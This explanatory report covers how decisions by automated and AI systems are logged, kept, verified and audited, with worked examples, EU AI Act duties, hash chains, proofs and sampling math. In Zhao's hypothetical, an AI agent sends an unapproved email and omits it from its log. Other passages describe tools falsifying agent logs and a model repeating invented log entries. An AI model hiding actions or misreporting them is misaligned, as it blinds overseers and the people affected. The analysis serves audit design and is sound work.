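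Brandes wrote three fictional records and made 164 faulty copies, each with one defect, to show what each check catches. The structure check rejected the 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank, so a record can have a valid structure and still answer none of the questions. Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, so the counts don't indicate how often real records fail.

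Two more fictional records passed all four checks. In one, Brandes rewrote a split vote as unanimous. The record was complete and consistent, so a reader could detect the lie only by comparing it with the voting platform's own log. In the other, a system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule for changes made after enrolment began, although this change had been made before then. That record was accurate, so a reader could find the error by comparing the dates and applying the rule correctly.

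A sufficient record can describe a wrong decision, and it is most valuable to the person affected when it does. No automatic check can establish that a record is sufficient, because people have to judge whether its answers are specific enough and compare them with outside evidence to know whether they are true.

Brandes also examined real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and platforms send a version of these statements to a public database. Brandes had a language model grade 25 statements from 25 platforms against the ten questions, then checked the grades. In 18 of them, or 24 under a stricter reading, the platform gave no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. Brandes notes that platforms can fill in a required field without answering the question. One had entered "VIDE", French for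 "empty", in the required field for the facts.

None of the 25 statements named a route for appeal. The law requires that information in the statements users receive. Brandes did not examine those statements, so users may have been better informed than the database suggests. An auditor working from the public database can't tell whether they were.

### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems. The requirement would not cover the blocked card payment, because the Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The requirement would cover the loan refusal in the previous section if the lender were in the EU and used an AI system to assess the applicant.

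Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events to log are those relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider, the company that developed the system or had it developed, to monitor it once it is on the market
- helping the operator monitor it in use

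The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a technical guide to the Act, advises deciding what to log based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

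Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the operator. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents those rules already require. If a lender uses a model on its supplier's servers, the supplier may control the logs, and the lender would have to ask for them before answering a complaint.

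Such a log might not help the loan applicant with the false missed payment. A human reviewer would need the credit file as it stood at the time of the decision, the score, the threshold and the model version. Article 12 lists none of these. Its three purposes all concern how the system is working, and a provider might meet them with error reports, update histories and accuracy figures that contain nothing about one applicant's file.

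What a record contains depends largely on how much detail the provider decides the article requires. Solozobov reads the article as requiring only the lightest records for the basic duty to record events, but the middle level for identifying risky situations. He recommends at least the middle level for every decision by a high-risk system, partly because the Act separately requires documentation that makes the system traceable. A lender that followed this advice would store its inputs, including the applicant's missed payment.

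Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't entitle a loan applicant to see the log. They would have to use their rights to access and explanation under the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act. The log matters to them indirectly, since the lender can't explain a decision accurately if it kept no record of it.

Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them, also exempts systems already in service when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore keep using a model from 2026 for years without having to keep the logs the Act requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

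### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into detailed requirements. When the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, authorities presume that products that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two logging standards fit together. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out the technical basis, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects that basis to the AI Act.

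In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and prEN 18229-1 was open for comment by national standards bodies. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* but still labels the European version a final draft. CEN, the European standards committee, expects to publish both in Europe in mid-2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

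CEN's draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or provider to verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft was not written with the people subject to decisions in mind. A credit model could pass both tests and still refuse someone because of a false entry in their file.

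CEN's draft international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, includes software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, and human oversight among its triggers for logging. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. An operator that adds a field in the second year may be unable to fill it in for the first, so people whose cases were decided early may have incomplete records.

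According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, outsiders need permission to see these logs and must guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them when no longer needed. A regulator or audit firm can offer such guarantees far more easily than a loan applicant.

### How long to keep records

A decision record must be kept for longer than a person has to appeal and longer than it takes to discover a fault that affects many people. The second period, called the detection lag, runs from the first wrong decision until someone who can stop the system notices the fault.

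Let A be the time limit for an appeal and R the time it takes to decide one. Let L be the detection lag and C the time it takes to correct the affected cases. The retention period T then has to satisfy

T ≥ max(A + R, L + C).

British bank customers can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event, and sometimes later if they couldn't have known about the problem. If a complaint made at the end of those six years takes six months to resolve, the bank needs its records for six and a half years. A bank that deleted them after six months would have little to show the ombudsman if a customer complained later.

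The detection lag, L, can be even longer. In a Dutch case about student grants, the earliest affected decisions were about a decade old when the fault was discovered. If an error affects the same number of people each year until someone notices it, and the operator deletes each record after a period T, the share of affected people whose records still exist at that point is T/L, up to 100 per cent.

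| Retention period | Error found after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (AI Act minimum) | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 3 years (Colorado's SB 26-189) | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 6 years (usual British ombudsman limit) | 100% | 100% | 60% |

After ten years, a six-month log would cover one affected person in 20. Colorado's three-year period would cover six in 20, leaving out those who had waited longest.

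The table assumes that the error is still happening when someone discovers it. If it has already stopped, fewer records survive. Bank of America stopped relying on its fraud filter alone about 13 months before the regulators' order of July 2022. If the bank had kept records for only six months and had not been told to preserve evidence, it would have deleted the last records of the filter-only decisions around December 2021, and the regulators could not have used them to work out whom the bank owed money.

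The AI Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but records of its decisions may be kept for less time. An auditor in the ninth year could read how the system was meant to work but might have no old decisions to test it on.

CEN's draft standard comes closer to solving the problem. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, it requires providers to plan to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, rather than for a fixed number of months. But providers have to estimate how long it will take to detect faults they don't yet know about, and they save money if they underestimate.

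### Keeping records and deleting personal data

Operators can't simply keep everything forever. The GDPR limits them to the personal data they need, for as long as they need it, and gives people a right to have data deleted in some circumstances. Old records also carry risks for the people in them. A list of everyone a bank once suspected of fraud could leak, or another department could start using it to decide who gets a loan.

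datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for data retention schedules. An operator that wants to hold as little data as possible may be tempted to treat it as the normal period, even though the Act asks for longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

The GDPR lets an operator refuse to delete data that a law obliges it to keep or that is necessary for legal claims. Article 18 also lets a person ask an operator to keep data that the operator no longer needs but the person needs for a legal claim. An operator can design its systems to suspend deletion whenever a complaint arrives or an audit begins, but none of these measures helps someone who doesn't yet know that anything went wrong.

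Hashing lets an operator keep evidence about data without keeping the data. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. If the lender stores a hash of the credit file, an auditor who obtains a copy of the file can confirm that it is the one the lender used. Without a copy, as Solozobov acknowledges, the auditor can't recover what the file contained, so the evidence of the missed payment would be lost. Hashing also protects simple values poorly. A computer can hash all 100,000 possible amounts from £0.01 to £1,000 in moments and see which one matches, unless the operator mixed a secret value into the data before hashing it.

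The operator can encrypt each person's data with a separate key, which an independent body can hold so that only authorised auditors can read the records. Destroying the key makes that person's data permanently unreadable but leaves the rest of the log intact. Somebody still has to decide when to destroy the key, because after that the person can't use the record to prove their case.

Operators could also delete records in stages. They might keep every full record until the deadline for appeals has passed, then keep only a random sample, with codes in place of names. Auditors could use the sample to estimate how often the system had been wrong years earlier, but they couldn't tell people whose records had been deleted whether the decisions about them were among the mistakes.

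To reach people affected by a fault discovered later, the operator would need to keep a short entry for everyone, identifying the person and giving the date, system version and result. If auditors found a fault in version 8.2, for example, the operator could write to everyone it had affected and ask for any evidence they still had. The ten required fields of the Decision Event Schema come close to such an entry, but they don't include the system version or the person's identity.

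## Proving a log is intact and reconstructing a past decision

An operator that keeps every record long enough can still change one before an auditor reads it. Suppose the bank that blocked the £84.20 payment learns that the cardholder has complained to the ombudsman. An employee with access to the log could raise the recorded score from 0.12 to 0.60 to make the block look better justified. With an ordinary database, nobody outside the bank could tell. An auditor therefore has to confirm that the records are unaltered before using them to reconstruct the bank's decision.

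### Hash chains

A hash chain makes such a change visible. The software stores a hash with each record and calculates it from that record and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here H is the hash function and i is the record's number. If the employee changes record 500, the stored h(500) no longer matches it. The employee can recalculate h(500), but then h(501) is wrong, because the software calculated it from the old h(500). Correcting each hash makes the next one wrong, until the end of the log.

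*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI agents may do and also numbers each log entry in sequence. A checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break and whether it was caused by a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry or altered contents.

An insider who controls the whole log can defeat this by recalculating every hash from record 500 onwards, which produces a chain as consistent as the old one. The insider can also cut entries off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, points out that any shortened chain is itself a valid chain, so the log looks as if it had always been that length. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents employees who can edit the log but don't know the key from recalculating the hashes, but the bank holds the key and can still do so.

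The bank therefore has to give the newest hash and the number of entries to someone it doesn't control. If the ombudsman receives h(1,000,000) on Monday, the bank cannot change any of the first million records on Tuesday without getting a different hash. The ombudsman only has to store a few dozen bytes.

Deleting personal data doesn't have to break the chain. *aiAuthZ* calculates each entry's hash from a hash of the data, so the chain still passes the check after the operator erases the data itself.

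### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

To check one record in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later hash up to the one the outsider holds. A Merkle tree is quicker. The operator hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. With four records:

a = H(h1, h2)
b = H(h3, h4)
root = H(a, b)

To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the bank supplies h4 and a. The customer's adviser hashes record 3, combines the result with h4 to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the root that the bank lodged earlier. The adviser sees no other customer's record. A million records need 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof consists of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

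Various outsiders can vouch for the root. A timestamping service signs it together with the time of receipt. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling and logging AI agents, uses ordinary timestamps at first and aims to move to "qualified" ones under the EU's eIDAS regulation. A court would presume that data with a qualified timestamp is intact unless someone showed otherwise. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes software that posts the roots to a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives another example, Certificate Transparency, which is a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The paper adds that if the operator runs the log itself, everyone still has to trust the operator.

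Until the operator lodges the next root, it can alter the latest records freely. A bank that lodges a root at midnight would have nearly ten hours to change the record of a payment it blocked at 14:03.

### Decisions missing from the log

These methods show only that nobody changed an entry after the operator lodged its hash. If the bank never logged the block, or logged it with a false score, the chain and the tree will still pass every check.

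Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a fictional firm whose AI agent sends emails. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes its integrity check and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message has to pass, recorded four, a mismatch nobody could have found from the agent's log alone. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its usual route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

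Zhao also proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends three approved emails. In the second, it also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log entries, signatures and externally stored hashes are identical in both, so anyone who reads only these has to reach the same verdict in both cases. The verdict "a person approved every email" would be wrong in the second. The firm's claim is easier to refute than to confirm, because it can be refuted with one email that demonstrably went out and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

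*Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator. Zhao's argument implies that this is possible only for entries that reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder*, by contrast, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the software that writes a log falsifies it. They gave the coding tool Aider a hash chain, then made it leave a language model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and record an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28. Software can also lose entries without anyone tampering with it. In one set of 28 runs, there were 19 in which SWE-agent, another coding tool, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that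 kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software itself.

A second record, kept by someone else, helped much more. The researchers' test environment kept its own log of the messages between the coding tool and the model. By comparing it with the tool's log, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. On another set of runs, panels of three people who had only the tool's log recognised 37 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the originals. A company with many connected systems would find it harder to capture everything than the researchers did, because their tasks lasted at most seven minutes and they controlled the whole environment.

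For card payments, an auditor could compare the bank's log with the card network's. For loans, the credit agency could confirm which files the lender had requested. Either check could reveal missing decisions, but not a false score, because neither the card network nor the credit agency sees the operator's model run.

### Committing to a rule in advance

Even a complete, unaltered log doesn't prove that the operator used the rule it claims to have used. A lender could show the regulator a fair credit rule and apply a different one. The lender can exclude this possibility by committing to its rule before it knows who will apply.

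A lender can use a cryptographic commitment to record its decision rule without revealing it. The lender hashes the rule's source code together with a secret random value and publishes the hash. Nobody can work out the code from the hash. If a court later orders the lender to reveal the code and the random value, anyone can check that they match the published hash, so the lender can't substitute a rule that looks better.

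For each application, the lender makes two further commitments, one to the applicant's data and one to the result. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result, without revealing anything else. An applicant who checks the proof knows that the lender used the same rule for everyone whose proof refers to the same rule commitment, but does not see the rule. The lender could also prove that the score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were different.

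Decisions that involve chance need another precaution. An agency that runs a visa lottery by computer could repeat the draw until the people it favours win. To prevent this, the software can calculate all its random choices from one starting number, called a seed. The agency commits to the software before an outsider helps choose the seed. An auditor who repeats the draw with that seed will get the same winners.

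These methods would not help a loan applicant whose credit file wrongly lists a missed payment. The lender would commit to the false data and correctly prove that its rule produces a refusal from that data. The proof doesn't show that the rule is lawful or sensible. A lender can also commit to gibberish or refuse to reveal the data it committed to. A court would then know that something was wrong, but not what the lender had done.

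### What proofs cost for language models

The computation needed to produce a proof depends on how much the decision itself required. A credit rule with a few dozen conditions requires very little, while a large language model performs billions of calculations for every token, or word fragment, it processes.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) produced proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with about 32 billion parameters. Proving a run of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof was 134.8 MiB, and checking it took 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Across the models and text lengths Solberg tested, making a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving was still 40 to 64 times faster, per parameter and token, than with the earlier system zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight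 Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

At Solberg's price, a lender that used such a model for 1,000 applications a day would pay $64 a day for proofs. A bank that used it for 10 million card payments a day would pay $640,000 a day and need more than 10,000 GPUs. Fraud models are usually far smaller, so their proofs should cost less.

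Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters, so the method suits open models. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the parameters secret, and its proofs are only about 18.8 MB per request for a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, however, each proof covers a single token of the answer. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to process the prompt.

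A proof may also concern a slightly different model from the one that made the decision. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. These proofs require exact arithmetic, so both Solberg and Anthropic replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Solberg's version gives the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. A lender that made a decision with the original and ran the proof on the whole-number version could therefore prove a different decision from the one it sent. To avoid this, it would have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions too.

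Song's alternative leaves the original model in place and checks randomly chosen parts of its computation afterwards. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)^k.

If half the computation is wrong, ten checks will all miss it about once in 1,000 times. But under Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the answer's tokens, and pass every time. Lowering this limit from half to 10 per cent raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the method for customers who suspect that a provider has secretly switched to a cheaper model, and the default may be good enough for them. The default is of little use to a loan applicant, because "approve" and "refuse" can differ by one token.

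### Replay and why it fails

A simpler method, for an auditor with access to the system, is to replay the decision by running the same version of the system on the same inputs. This works well for written rules, which always give the same result for the same inputs.

With other systems, replay often fails. The operator may have deleted the old version of its model, or rented the model from a supplier that has since retired that version. The customer's file may have changed. In the card example, the bank also used an outside company's check of the customer's device, and the bank cannot make that company rerun its old software.

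Replaying an AI agent's steps can do new harm because some of those steps are actions. If one step sent an email, repeating it sends the email again. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, therefore wants developers to state which of an agent's tools are safe to run twice and to save any external data each tool read, along with the time.

Language models can give different answers to identical prompts even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove chance. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd.

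The answers differed because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it groups the additions inside the model. Computers round as they add, so a different grouping gives a slightly different total. When two possible next words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. With software that keeps the grouping fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. Even then, a different graphics chip or software version can change the answer, so the operator has to record the chip and version as well.

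If a reviewer replays a loan refusal 100 times and gets 60 refusals and 40 approvals, the applicant's result depended heavily on chance. The reviewer still can't tell from this why the original run ended in a refusal, but the role of chance could be a better reason to overturn it than anything in the lender's explanation.

### Reproducing a decision and judging it

A perfect replay shows only that the system would make the same decision again, which is also true of a faulty system. Solozobov (2026) observes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether it was proper. To judge that, an auditor also needs to know whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the task, and whether a human should have stepped in.

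In Solozobov's example, a fraud model scores a payment at 0.72. The threshold for review is 0.75, so the payment goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. A replay gives 0.72 again. The score may have been wrong, or the threshold may have been too high for that type of payment. An auditor can investigate the threshold only if the bank recorded why it chose 0.75.

Solozobov also rated how well four types of system could fill the six groups of fields in the Decision Event Schema. Systems that follow written rules can fill five. Systems that combine rules with machine learning can partly fill the groups, and systems that use only machine learning do worse. AI agents cannot properly fill any of them, because they spread the decision, the evidence and the responsibility across several programs and companies. The ratings come from Solozobov's analysis of the designs, not from tests on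 working systems.

Recording the options the system rejected also helps. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a record that lists every option considered, the policies that excluded some of them and the version of each policy. In a test on published software policies, each decision could be reconstructed from its record alone. An auditor could answer all six audit questions from these records, but only two from an ordinary log. However, Chernov chose the questions, and the test covered yes-or-no rules, not how a system ranks the remaining options.

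### Finding the step that caused an agent's decision

An agent that handles loan applications might retrieve a credit file, have a language model assess it, and use another program to issue the decision. If the decision is wrong, an auditor has to find out which step caused the error. Mahale defines four levels of traceability, each including the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What an auditor can do | What the operator has to record |
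|---|---|---|
| L0 | Read how the system works in general | Technical documentation and whatever events the provider chose to log |
| L1 | List the steps behind one decision in order | Each step's type, input and output, and the rule that produced the final result |
| L2 | Rerun the decision with one step changed | The source of every random choice, hardware and software versions, and outside data as it stood at the time |
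| L3 | Defend the finding against someone who disputes it | The same records for as long as the technical documentation, who holds each part, and how often the method gave no usable answer |

According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already reach L1, but finding a cause takes L2, which the EU's AI Act does not require. People have been able to request explanations under Article 86 since August 2026, but no one has to keep the logs that could support those explanations until December 2027.

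Developers can make an agent's log more useful by including the plans it rejected and the retrieved information that influenced it. OpenAI has suggested also giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, so they can check its work without approving every step. Google warns that such logs need their own protection because they may contain sensitive data. If agents from several companies contribute to one decision, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records linked.

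Mahale shows why L2 is necessary with an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. Suppose the steps belong to a loan agent:

1. It looks up the address of a branch, which has no effect on the decision.
2. It retrieves the credit file. A 1 means that it found a missed payment.
3. It chooses a layout for the letter, which has no effect either.
4. It issues the decision, copying step 2 nine times out of ten and doing the opposite otherwise.

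The result is y = 0.5 × step 2 + 0.5 × step 4, where a higher y counts against the applicant. In the original run, steps 2 and 4 both gave 1, so y was 1. An auditor redoes one step at a time and measures the average change in y.

| Step redone | Later steps make new random choices | Later steps keep the original random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branch address | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Credit file | −0.50 | −0.50 |
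| 3. Letter layout | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Decision | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the middle column, looking up the branch address seems to matter as much as retrieving the credit file, because redoing step 1 also makes the agent redo step 2, whose result in this model is a coin toss. In the right-hand column, the irrelevant steps have no effect. An auditor can produce that column only if the developer made the agent's random choices repeatable. This takes no extra work at the design stage, but nobody can do it for decisions already made.

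The better method can still miss a cause. In about one run in ten, step 4 does the opposite of step 2. If step 2 gives a, the result in those runs is 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a), which is 0.5 whether a is 0 or 1. Redoing the retrieval doesn't change the result because its two effects cancel out. An auditor who finds no effect therefore can't conclude that the step was harmless.

The "cause" of a decision can also mean either the last step that affected it or the step that affected it most. In 60 runs, Mahale compared this method with an existing one that picks the last step with a detectable effect. The existing method always picked step 4, where the outcome became final, but the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the runs. An applicant whose credit file is wrong needs to hear about the retrieval, because the file has to be corrected. Mahale has not tried any of this on a real agent, and has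 planned in detail an experiment to test whether ordinary monitoring tools identify the true causes, but no suitable live system was available.

### Whether an explanation is the true reason

Operators often produce an explanation only when someone asks for one. For machine-learning models, a common technique is feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs.

Suppose a fraud model starts every payment at 2 per cent and adds 10 percentage points only if both the shop is new to the customer and the customer's address has recently changed. The blocked £84.20 payment meets both conditions, so it scores 12 per cent. If an analyst removes either fact and keeps the other, the score falls by 10 points, so this method credits the two facts with 20 points between them, twice what they added. Another method splits the 10 points equally. A third adds the facts one after the other and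 gives all 10 points to whichever comes last. None of these calculations contains a mistake, but one could lead the bank to blame the shop and another to blame the change of address, when the true reason is the combination.

Methods for identifying which internal parts of a model produced a result, for instance by switching parts off, have the same weakness. In an earlier study, Mahale compared pairs of reasonable ways to carry out such an analysis, and the conclusion changed in 73.2 per cent of the pairs. An operator that can choose its method after receiving a complaint could therefore choose the explanation that suits it best.

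If an operator stores a language model's written reasoning as the reason for a decision, the record contains only the model's own account. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to explain what agents had done and quote their evidence from the logs. Depending on the model, only 41 to 69 per cent of the quotations rested on anything other than the agent's own words, and the models overestimated this share by 18 to 55 percentage points. The researchers also asked one of the models 14 times what had happened in logs that contained an invented sentence, and each time it repeated the sentence as the agent's own report. These results show that a second model is a poor check on the first one's account, though they don't measure how often written reasoning differs from what led to an answer.

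A reviewer can test the stated reason for a decision by changing the fact it cites and rerunning the model. Suppose a lender's model refused an applicant and the stated reason was a missed payment. The reviewer can run the model 100 times with the missed payment and 100 times without it, since the answers vary by chance and a single run of each kind would prove little. A fall from 95 refusals to 20 would show that the missed payment mattered. If there are still 94 refusals, either the missed payment played no part or another reason was enough by itself, and the reviewer can remove other suspected reasons to find out which.

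A test like this could also provide the kind of explanation suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but only while the operator can still run the model version that made the decision.

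## How an after-the-fact audit finds errors

Complete, unaltered records let an auditor work out how a system reached a decision, but not how often its decisions are wrong. Suppose a benefits agency's software decided a million claims last year. To measure its error rate, an auditor has to:

1. choose the class of decisions to examine
2. draw cases from that class
3. establish the right answer in each case
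4. compare it with the software's answer
5. estimate how many decisions in the whole class are wrong
6. report the result and how the audit reached it

### From choosing a class to writing the report

An audit can find errors only in the kinds of decisions it examines, so one that looks only at refusals will miss wrongful approvals. American states regularly audit their unemployment insurance, sampling about 24,000 cases a year in total and 360 to 480 per state, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*. The programme samples both paid and denied claims, as the department explained when it renewed the rules in 2025.

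The auditor should draw the cases at random rather than let the operator pick them. Appealed cases are a poor substitute for a random sample, because people choose which decisions to appeal. To prove that nobody rigged the draw, the auditor can use a random seed that an outsider helps to choose, as in the visa lottery.

Most of the work in an audit is establishing what the right decision was. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the operator's records, such as a letter from an employer, because the records themselves may be wrong. The reviewer also needs a standard, and can either decide the case afresh or accept any decision that a reasonable official might have made. The second standard counts fewer decisions as errors. A report for ACUS, a US federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, cites two judges in the same office who heard similar disability claims. One granted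 89 per cent of them and the other 19 per cent. When decisions depend this much on judgment, an auditor should have two reviewers decide some of the cases separately and publish how often they agree.

Reviewers' own mistakes matter most when errors are rare. Suppose the software gets 1 per cent of claims wrong. The reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the wrong decisions, but they also mark 1 per cent of the correct ones as wrong. They will report an error rate of

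0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.89 per cent,

and more than half of the "errors" will be their own. A second review of every case marked as wrong removes most of these.

The audit report has to define what counts as an error, explain how the auditor selected the cases, and give the number checked and the margin of uncertainty. As ACUS points out, the public can't interpret an agency's accuracy rate without knowing the exact criteria behind it.

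### When a refusal hides the outcome

A benefit claim usually has a right answer before the decision, because the claimant either met the conditions or didn't. But a loan decision is partly a prediction, and if the lender refuses, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can observe whether they would have returned to court.

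Suppose a lender approves 80,000 of 100,000 applications, and 4,000 of those borrowers default. A decision counts as wrong if the lender approved someone who defaulted or refused someone who would have repaid. The number of wrong decisions is between 4,000 and 24,000, depending on how many of the 20,000 people refused would have repaid. More data about approved borrowers will not narrow that range. For some questions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only such ranges unless it adds assumptions. One is that, among people with the same recorded details, those the lender refused would have behaved like those it approved. Another is that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.

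Auditors sometimes test a model only on approved applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that this systematically misrepresents the model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a measure based on accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected. For example, a lender can treat approved men and women alike while wrongly refusing far more women.

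The most reliable way to check refusals is to approve some applicants at random and track whether they repay. Kreditech, a German lender, once granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted by scoring. The scoring normally accepted about 69 per cent of applicants. If the 1,967 resembled the usual mix, those it would have refused defaulted roughly three times as often as those it would have accepted. That suggests the scoring worked, but it doesn't mean that most refusals were right. If 10 per cent of accepted borrowers defaulted, for example, about a third of the refused applicants would have defaulted and the rest would have repaid.

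A bank could likewise let through a random 1 per cent of the payments it would otherwise block. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, explains that payment companies are reluctant to do this because it lets fraud through, and regulations or the product may not allow it. Manual review is slow and unreliable. Even for payments that go through, the best evidence of fraud is often a chargeback, which comes only after the cardholder disputes the payment.

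Tocker's statistical alternative matches each blocked payment with ten allowed payments that had a similar predicted risk of fraud and looks at how those turned out. Tocker tested this on a public set of card payments with known outcomes, treating 100 of them as blocked. On average, the estimated share of fraud was wrong by 3.3 percentage points. In a simulation where the risk model did not suit the data, however, ranges that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time did so only 76 per cent. The method also needs comparable payments that went through. If a bank blocks everything above a 10 per cent risk and matches payments on that same score, it has no allowed payments to compare with a blocked one at 12 per cent.

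Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used a randomised trial to test similar methods in lending. They found that guessing the outcomes of rejected applications was difficult and improved scoring models only modestly. Correcting how lenders evaluate their models was more promising.

An auditor can still find many wrongful refusals without knowing which applicants would have repaid. For example, if the lender's data included a missed payment that never happened, the auditor can compare the lender's decision with the one it should have made on accurate data.

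### How many cases to check

If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one error, the auditor has to bring this down to 5 per cent, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

cases, rounded up.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
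| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For a small error rate p, the random sample size n needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error is roughly 3/p. Conversely, if an auditor checks 299 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking 299 supports nearly the same conclusion for a million decisions as for 50,000.

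Measuring the rate takes more cases than finding one error. The usual margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the auditor checks 3,000 of the benefits agency's million decisions and finds that 1 per cent of them are wrong, the margin of error is about 0.36 percentage points. The auditor can report that between 6,400 and 13,600 people received a wrong decision.

The sample will contain about 30 of the roughly 10,000 people affected by the problem, because each had only a 0.3 per cent chance of being included. The audit therefore shows the agency roughly how many people are affected but leaves about 9,970 of them unidentified.

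The agency's next step depends on what went wrong in the 30 cases. If the software misread the same form in all of them, the agency can search its records for everyone who submitted that form. If the 30 errors have nothing visible in common, the agency can find the other errors only by deciding every case again. At 20 minutes per case, that takes 1,000 hours for 3,000 cases and about 333,000 hours for a million, which is a year's work for about 200 people.

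### Small groups and confident mistakes

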